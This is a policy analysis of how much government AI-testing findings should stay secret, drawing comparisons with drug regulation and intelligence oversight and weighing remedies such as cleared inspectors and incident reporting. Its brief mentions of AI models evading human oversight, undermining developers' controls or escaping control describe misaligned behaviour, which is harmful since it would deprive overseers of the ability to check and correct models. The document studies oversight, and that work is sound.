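American regulators have also tried voluntary supervision of financial firms, with bad results. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission set up a programme in which large investment banks assessed their own risks under its supervision. Congress had not given the agency the authority to make banks take part, and a bank that disliked the programme could leave. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, the agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after firms such as Bear Stearns had failed to assess the danger of falling house prices.

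### Drug reviews that outsiders can check

Medicine regulators publish much more than the others, even though drug companies have valuable trade secrets. Since 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to post its review of any drug with a new active ingredient within 30 days of approving it. The published file must include a summary of any important disagreements among the reviewers and how they settled them. The agency removes trade secrets, such as manufacturing details, before publishing the file.

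Outsiders have used these files to catch misleading evidence. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared FDA reviews of 74 trials with their published versions in medical journals. The drug seemed to work in 94% of the published trials, but the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. Companies and researchers had left many of the disappointing trials unpublished or presented them as successes.

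For years the FDA kept most of its rejection letters secret, so companies could describe them as they liked. In a 2015 BMJ study, Peter Lurie and his FDA colleagues compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases. In 18% of cases the company had issued no press release, and in another 21% the release mentioned none of the agency's reasons. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients taking the drug, but only one of the companies said so publicly. The FDA began publishing these letters in bulk in 2025.

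Developers have similar freedom when they describe what government testers found in their models. Lurie's study does not show that AI companies are equally selective, but an agency could check using the same method. The FDA only had to compare its own letters with public statements.

The European Medicines Agency goes further and publishes companies' clinical reports, which can run to thousands of pages for a single drug. In the first year it released about 1.3 million pages and removed commercially confidential details from roughly 0.01% of them, though companies had asked for many more redactions. The agency later suspended most publication for several years because it moved from London to Amsterdam, so even a well-designed disclosure rule depends on having staff to carry it out.

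Clinical reports matter most when a government is about to spend money on a drug. Britain spent £424 million stockpiling the flu drug Tamiflu. After a long campaign for the full trial reports, Tom Jefferson and colleagues (2014) reported in the BMJ that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and they found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. A 2015 study in The Lancet reached a more favourable conclusion about hospital admissions. Both groups had access to the trial data, so scientists could argue about the evidence in public.

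### Judges who oversee spies

Intelligence agencies cannot publish most of their work, so some countries appoint people to examine it in secret. In Britain, current or former senior judges serving as judicial commissioners must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants after a minister has signed them. They work under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose inspectors also visit the agencies and read their files. The commissioner reports every year to the prime minister, who can remove sensitive passages before Parliament receives the report.

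In February 2019 MI5 told the commissioner that it had been storing intercepted data without proper limits on who could copy it or how long it was kept. Senior MI5 staff had known about the problem for some time, and the judges had been approving warrants based on incorrect assurances. The commissioner sent in inspectors and demanded more evidence before approving further warrants. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had held some data unlawfully since late 2014. The commissioner's powers worked well once MI5 had reported the problem, but his office's earlier inspections had not exposed it.

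America's Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court usually hears only from the government. In 2011 one of its judges found that the NSA was collecting as many as 56,000 purely domestic communications a year. He ruled this part of its surveillance unconstitutional, and the NSA changed its methods. The judge also noted that the government had admitted, for the third time in under three years, to misdescribing a major surveillance programme to the court.

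The court was less successful when it had to decide the legal question of whether a whole programme should exist. From 2006 its judges repeatedly approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The public learned of this only from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. Civil liberties lawyers could then sue, and in 2015 a federal appeals court heard both sides argue over the statute those judges had relied on and ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme. Congress soon provided for outside lawyers to argue in the surveillance court's important cases and for the government to publish versions of the court's significant rulings.

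Even judges with full clearance may not notice what an application leaves out. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The court had approved all four. The inspector general had compared the applications with the FBI's files, which the judges normally did not see.

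### What the better arrangements have in common

The more successful systems keep a narrow set of things secret. NASA conceals who made a mistake but publishes many accounts of what happened. INPO keeps its evaluations private, but plants still have to report significant events to the NRC, which makes those reports public. The FDA redacts a drug's manufacturing details but publishes its reviewers' doubts. The law requires the NRC to give Congress both a classified and an unclassified report on its security tests, so the public gets some account of the results while details of a plant's defences stay secret.

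Serious cases are also reported outside the confidential channel. NASA passes on reports of accidents and crimes, and INPO alerts the NRC when a plant has serious problems. The arrangements work less well when overseers have to rely on what the organisation under review chooses to tell them. The FAA, Britain's judicial commissioners and the surveillance court had considerable legal power, but each missed something important that was already in someone else's files. In several of these cases, an inspector general, a committee with subpoena power or an opposing lawyer uncovered more because they could read the original records or dispute the official account.

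Disclosure is more dependable when an event triggers it. A drug's approval starts a 30-day deadline for disclosure, and an expensive bank failure leads to a mandatory review by an inspector general. The Federal Reserve could not have prevented that review after Silicon Valley Bank failed, although it could have kept the bank's documents confidential.

These comparisons come from a few fields and were not experiments, so we can't tell whether more or less confidentiality would have made aviation and nuclear power safer. The evidence is strongest for drug reviews, where researchers could compare the secret record with the public one and count the differences.

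### What does not transfer to AI testing

Much of the success of these arrangements depends on legal powers that AI testers often lack. Pilots report to NASA partly because the FAA could otherwise fine them or suspend their licences. AISI and CAISI cannot fine a developer, so they have no penalty to waive in exchange for a report. Drug companies submit unfavourable trials because they cannot sell the drug without approval. They keep applying even though the FDA's reviews are published, whereas an AI developer that dislikes publicity can withdraw from voluntary testing.

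INPO's peer pressure would also be hard to reproduce among AI developers. Its members believed that one more serious accident could close every nuclear plant in the country, and they knew that the NRC could shut down any of their own. One utility's chief executive said, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." AI developers might also suffer together after a disaster, but they compete much more directly than utilities did and can gain customers when a rival is embarrassed.

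NASA can protect people who report safety problems by removing their names because it receives about 100,000 reports a year from a large workforce. Only a few companies train frontier models, so removing a developer's name may conceal little, as with California's anonymised incident figures. An AI reporting system could still protect individual employees by removing their names.

Aviation and nuclear regulators have decades of incident records that they can compare. The NRC can track unplanned shutdowns and workers' radiation doses from year to year, and it used that record to justify cutting inspections. AI testers have only a few years of results, on models that developers replace within months, and many of the results are secret. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers than AISI or CAISI, but it gained them too recently to have such a record.

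Of these fields, intelligence oversight depends least on a history of accidents. An inspector with clearance can check whether officials followed their own procedures, told the truth about a test or recorded a developer's objection, even without accident statistics. The inspector would need the procedures, the raw test results and enough technical help to understand them.

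## Which remedies would close which gaps, and at what cost?

Publishing the rules for AI testing would expose few secrets, and governments could publish most of them without new laws. Checking the secret findings is harder, because someone has to read them, keep them secure and stay independent of both the developer and the officials.

### Publishing the rules

CAISI, AISI and the developers could publish their testing agreements with only a few redactions, such as the details of a secure test site. The public would then know whether a developer can block a report and how long testers must keep a finding confidential. Transluce, a much smaller nonprofit lab, has shown that this is possible. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses who pays for the lab's work at OpenAI, who approves its staff and what it cannot publish. But publishing the agreements would not reveal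 informal pressure, such as the White House's request that developers keep new models from AISI.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), AI governance consultant Michelle De Mooy accepts that the government should review dangerous models and classify some technical details. But De Mooy proposes judging the White House's testing framework by whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress can find out which models it covers, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can object and what the public will learn.

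Export rules for encryption already work this way. The government publishes the key lengths that bring a product under control but keeps its assessment methods secret. For AI, officials could publish a computing-power threshold and the kinds of capability that concern them, while keeping the tests classified. De Mooy warns that computing power is only a rough screen, because cheap additional training can make a model more dangerous without taking it over the threshold.

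Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, notes that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A general description of the benchmark would not reveal them, since officials have already said in the order that they are looking for cyber capabilities. The greater risk is that officials would make the description so vague that no developer could predict whether its model was covered.

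Publishing the criteria for choosing trusted partners would expose even less. Roughly 100 organisations had early access when De Mooy wrote. If the government published a rule that partners must run critical infrastructure and be able to keep a model secure, a rejected hospital would know what to improve. Officials could still apply the rule unevenly, so they should also name the partners once the model is on general sale, except where doing so would help an attacker.

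De Mooy also wants annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long each review took and which of five outcomes it had, from clearance to a restriction under a named law. These figures would be more useful than CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations, which does not distinguish a two-day check from a blocked release. With so few developers, readers could often guess which company a figure referred to, but this matters less once the company's model is on sale.

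An agency might not publish the figures. De Mooy suggests that repeated failures to publish should end the programme unless Congress renews it. That would give agencies a strong incentive to publish, but it could also shut down useful safety tests because of a late report.

### End dates, reasons and appeals

The 2009 executive order on classification already requires officials to choose a date or event for declassifying a document. If they can't settle on an earlier date, the default is ten years, by which time nobody will be using the AI model. For a software flaw, officials could choose the date when most users have installed the patch. They would then have to give a written reason to extend the secrecy.

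Legislators would have to add the same kind of end date to the exemptions in the 2015 cybersecurity Act and California's SB 53, which have none. The main danger is that a method that looks obsolete may still work on the next model. Officials may also renew everything out of caution, so the annual figures should include the number of renewals.

De Mooy would also give developers protections that Anthropic lacked in June. The review would have a deadline, and if it passed, the developer could release its model unless the government named a legal power to stop it and explained why. The developer would receive the evidence and reasoning, apart from narrow security redactions, and could appeal to a different government authority.

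The president could order officials to give reasons, but only Congress could give developers a court-enforceable right to those reasons. Telling a developer about a flaw in its own model exposes little, although officials might need to conceal an intelligence source. Appeals could still be ineffective if they took longer than the delay, or if the official hearing them answered to the same people in the White House. They would also do little for the public unless the government later published the decisions.

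### Checking the secret findings

Congress could create an inspector with a security clearance and the right to follow a single review through CAISI, the NSA, the export bureau and the White House. No departmental inspector general can do this today. In Britain, the prime minister could ask the Intelligence and Security Committee to oversee AISI. Neither change would make secret information public.

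Such an inspector would be better at judging whether officials had behaved properly than whether a model was safe. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so standards can't depend on evaluators' private judgement. Cyber tests are easier to check because another team can repeat an attack. The inspector would still need technical staff and protection from a president who disliked the results.

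An inspector of government cannot examine a model that the developer never submitted. A legal power of access would close that gap, and Britain's business committee has already identified the lack of one. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that Executive Order 14409 rejects mandatory licensing while building the benchmark that a mandatory system would need. Congress could therefore start from that benchmark. But compulsory access would put more secrets in government hands, and a developer in another country could ignore it.

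Independent audits would check developers' claims about themselves, which government testers do only in part. Illinois will require such audits from 2028. Their usual weakness is that the company chooses and pays its auditor.

### What the proposals in Washington would do

The most detailed federal proposal began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which is still a discussion draft. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) invited public comment on it in June. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the draft would override some state laws and that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements. In July its two sponsors, a Republican and a Democrat, turned one part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce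 Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to have an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would assess whether the company's safeguards were adequate, including for models the company used only internally. At least every six months, it would report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings first.

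The developer would publish a redacted copy within 30 days and justify each kind of redaction. The department, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could challenge a redaction as too broad, but a journalist could not. A Commerce official would decide the challenge, after reading the full report if necessary. The bill exempts these reports from the Freedom of Information Act and protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. Officials would have far more evidence than they do now, but the public and the courts would depend on them to use it.

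The bill is less clear about whether officials would see the full annual audits. One clause gives them only a redacted copy, while another requires developers to send the department an unredacted copy of anything they redact for publication. Congress would need to resolve this conflict, or developers could argue that they only have to provide the redacted copy.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to state the facts and reasons in writing, describe any fix that would remove the risk, and say what would end the order. These rules would have addressed several of the complaints Anthropic made in June. But the bill's audit and reporting duties apply to developers, and would not require CAISI or the NSA to publish anything about their own reviews.

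The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous behaviour or capabilities in models the department had designated. Reportable incidents would include attempts to evade human oversight and disasters that developers avoided only by luck. Unlike under California's law, developers would generally have to report even if no one had been hurt. Developers that failed to comply could face fines of up to $2 million a day.

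If a report described an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, the department would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. When one party controls both chambers, eight of the ten would belong to that party, because the bill leaves out the committees' senior minority members. Less urgent incidents would reach Congress only if the developer later added to its first report. The public would have no right to see any of the reports.

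LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists one Republican sponsor and no action after the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June. If the current Congress doesn't pass both bills before it ends on 3 January 2027, they will expire and their supporters would have to reintroduce them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), offers an outline rather than a bill. He proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company. The government could also block risky training, and developers would face limits on how quickly they could use one model to build a much stronger one. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. Amodei's outline would help most with the secrets that developers keep from everyone. It would also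 make government accountability more important, because officials who could stop a training run would have much more power than those who now ask for a 30-day look.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

Anthropic has already put part of that outline into practice. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access.

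These terms improve on earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have stopped the review or removed any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Greater access meant more secrets to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

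Even so, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. AISI and CAISI rarely publish such a direct judgement on whether a developer is right about its own risks.

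OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. They publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine OpenAI's controls, and can tell the public about the limits on their work.

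Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. It can read the raw reasoning of several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but under the agreement it cannot publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI refused and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes one reason to be lenient.

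Transluce itself says this is not employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short of that pledge but welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them.

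The assessors at both companies are only partly accountable to the public. The public can read and criticise their reports, but the developer decides how much the assessors see and whether to act on their findings. The assessors have no duty to give Congress or CAISI the unredacted reports. Their work is still valuable because they can see things that government testers, who don't know how developers train their models, cannot. A law could preserve this access and require the unredacted reports to go to a public body, as the FRONTIER Act would.

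| Remedy | Gap it would close | Who must act | What it could expose | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish testing agreements | Nobody outside knows the terms | Agencies and developers | Some security procedures | Officials make informal requests instead |
| Publish thresholds and partner criteria | Nobody can tell a fair choice from favouritism | The president, or the agencies running reviews | Which broad capabilities worry officials | The wording is too vague, or developers train around it |
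| Annual statistics | Congress can't see how the system treats developers | Reviewing agencies | Occasionally, which developer a figure describes | Totals conceal individual cases |
| Secrecy that expires | Records stay secret after the danger has passed | Officials for classified files; legislators for legal exemptions | Methods that still work on newer models | Officials renew it automatically |
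| Written reasons and appeal | Developers can't answer the case against them | The president; Congress for an enforceable right | Hints about intelligence sources | Appeals take too long or lack independence |
| Cleared inspector | No outsider can compare the findings with the decision | Congress; in Britain, the prime minister | Nothing publicly, if the inspector keeps the files secure | Dismissal, or too little technical help |
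| Legal power of access | Developers can refuse a test | Congress or Parliament | Nothing publicly, but officials hold more secrets | Foreign developers refuse, or officials abuse the power |
| Independent audit | Nobody checks developers' safety claims | Legislators, or developers voluntarily | Trade secrets, to the auditor | The developer chooses the auditor and redacts the report |

### Would disclosure make developers share less?

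This objection applies to only some of the remedies. It matters most for test results, incident reports and audits, which contain information the developer chose or was forced to hand over. A developer loses little when the government publishes a threshold, a list of criteria or a count of reviews, because that information is the government's own.

Developers that share information voluntarily can stop, but the evidence that publicity makes them stop is mixed. When the 2015 cybersecurity act lapsed, companies lost their immunity from lawsuits as well as their exemption from records requests, so any that stopped sharing threat data may have feared lawsuits more than publicity. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI is also unclear evidence, since the White House may have requested it.

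METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a published report. The companies had some control over redactions. Because they volunteered, the pilot provides little evidence about developers that would refuse, but it does show that leading developers will accept a public assessment if they can protect some details.

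A company that has to report can't opt out without breaking the law or leaving the market, but it can look less hard for problems or report as little as possible. Danish aviation offers some evidence on whether protecting people who report helps. In 2001, Denmark made incident reporting compulsory and promised people who reported confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports the year before the change and several hundred in the first year after it. Because Denmark introduced these measures together, nobody can say how much confidentiality contributed. The reports also came from individuals afraid for their jobs, and large companies with lawyers may respond differently.

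Drug companies keep applying for approval even though regulators publish their reviews, but AI laws are too new to have produced similar evidence. California, for example, has not yet published its first combined figures on incidents.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report incidents, but would give them protections that Congress has usually offered only for voluntary reports. Governments could not use a report to regulate the developer or punish it for the incident, though they could use facts they had obtained independently. This should make reports more candid. The drawback is that a regulator who learned of reckless conduct from a report would have to prove it from other evidence.

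Disclosure would probably discourage some voluntary sharing, especially if it exposed details that rivals could use or came before the problem was fixed. Even if early release might deter a developer, the evidence does not support keeping a finding secret forever. Governments could promise confidentiality for a fixed period and tell developers in advance what they will publish afterwards.

### Leaks, delay and political misuse

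Every additional reader gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed in a security update that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May. They tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. Reading files at the developer's or agency's office reduces the risk, and the FRONTIER Act would let developers restrict auditors' notes and copies. But an auditor who can't keep evidence will struggle to defend a disputed finding.

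Delaying the release of a strong cyber model also keeps banks and hospitals from using it to find their own weaknesses, and a rival abroad may release one while American officials are still writing the reasons for their decision. CAISI has a small budget, and staff who are preparing statistics or answering appeals can't be testing models. A fixed deadline protects developers from slow officials, but if it runs out before the tests are finished, a dangerous model may go on sale. Audits and inspections cause less delay because they can take place after release, but at that point they can only prevent later mistakes.

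Politicians could misuse almost any of these remedies. A president could use a power of access to harass a company that had criticised the administration, and a committee chair could quote one alarming sentence from a long technical report to attack a rival's policy. Testers who expect to be quoted this way may write less candidly. An inspector could also be partisan. Secrecy can be misused too, as Hickok argued when warning that the present order lets the administration pick winners and losers. Published criteria and written reasons would leave evidence for a judge or a later Congress, though they would not stop a determined official.

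### A 20-day delay

Suppose a developer has announced that it will release a model on 1 March. In late February, government testers find that the model can break into a widely used hospital records system by combining two unknown software flaws. Officials ask the developer to wait, and it releases the model on 21 March.

The maker of the records system has to patch its software, and hospitals have to install the patch. The AI developer also has to add safeguards that stop ordinary users from getting the model to carry out similar attacks. Testers can check the safeguards before 21 March, but some hospitals may take weeks longer to install the patch.

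| When | What the government could publish |
|---|---|
| At once | That a review has delayed the release; that the concern is a cyber capability; which official made the request and whether the developer agreed; when the delay will end unless officials renew it |
| After both fixes | What the flaws were; when testers found them and told the software maker; what kind of safeguard the developer added and whether it passed a new test; the reasons for the delay; most of the organisations that had early access |
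| Never | The prompts and working attack code; the classified test questions; the developer's trade secrets |

The first notice would help attackers little, since it would not name the records system and they could not yet use the model. It might encourage someone to try to steal the model, but a developer of frontier models has to expect such attempts anyway. If the developer had not announced the model, officials could reasonably wait until its release to disclose the review.

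The developer would receive the evidence and written reasons in February, and the software maker the details of the flaws. To extend the delay, officials would have to explain why the new safeguards were not enough. The developer might reply on appeal that a competitor's model, already on sale, could carry out the same attack.

The public could not judge that argument in March without learning how the attack worked, but a cleared inspector could judge it by comparing the tests of both models. If officials had let the competitor release its model without delay, the inspector could tell Congress so without describing the attack.
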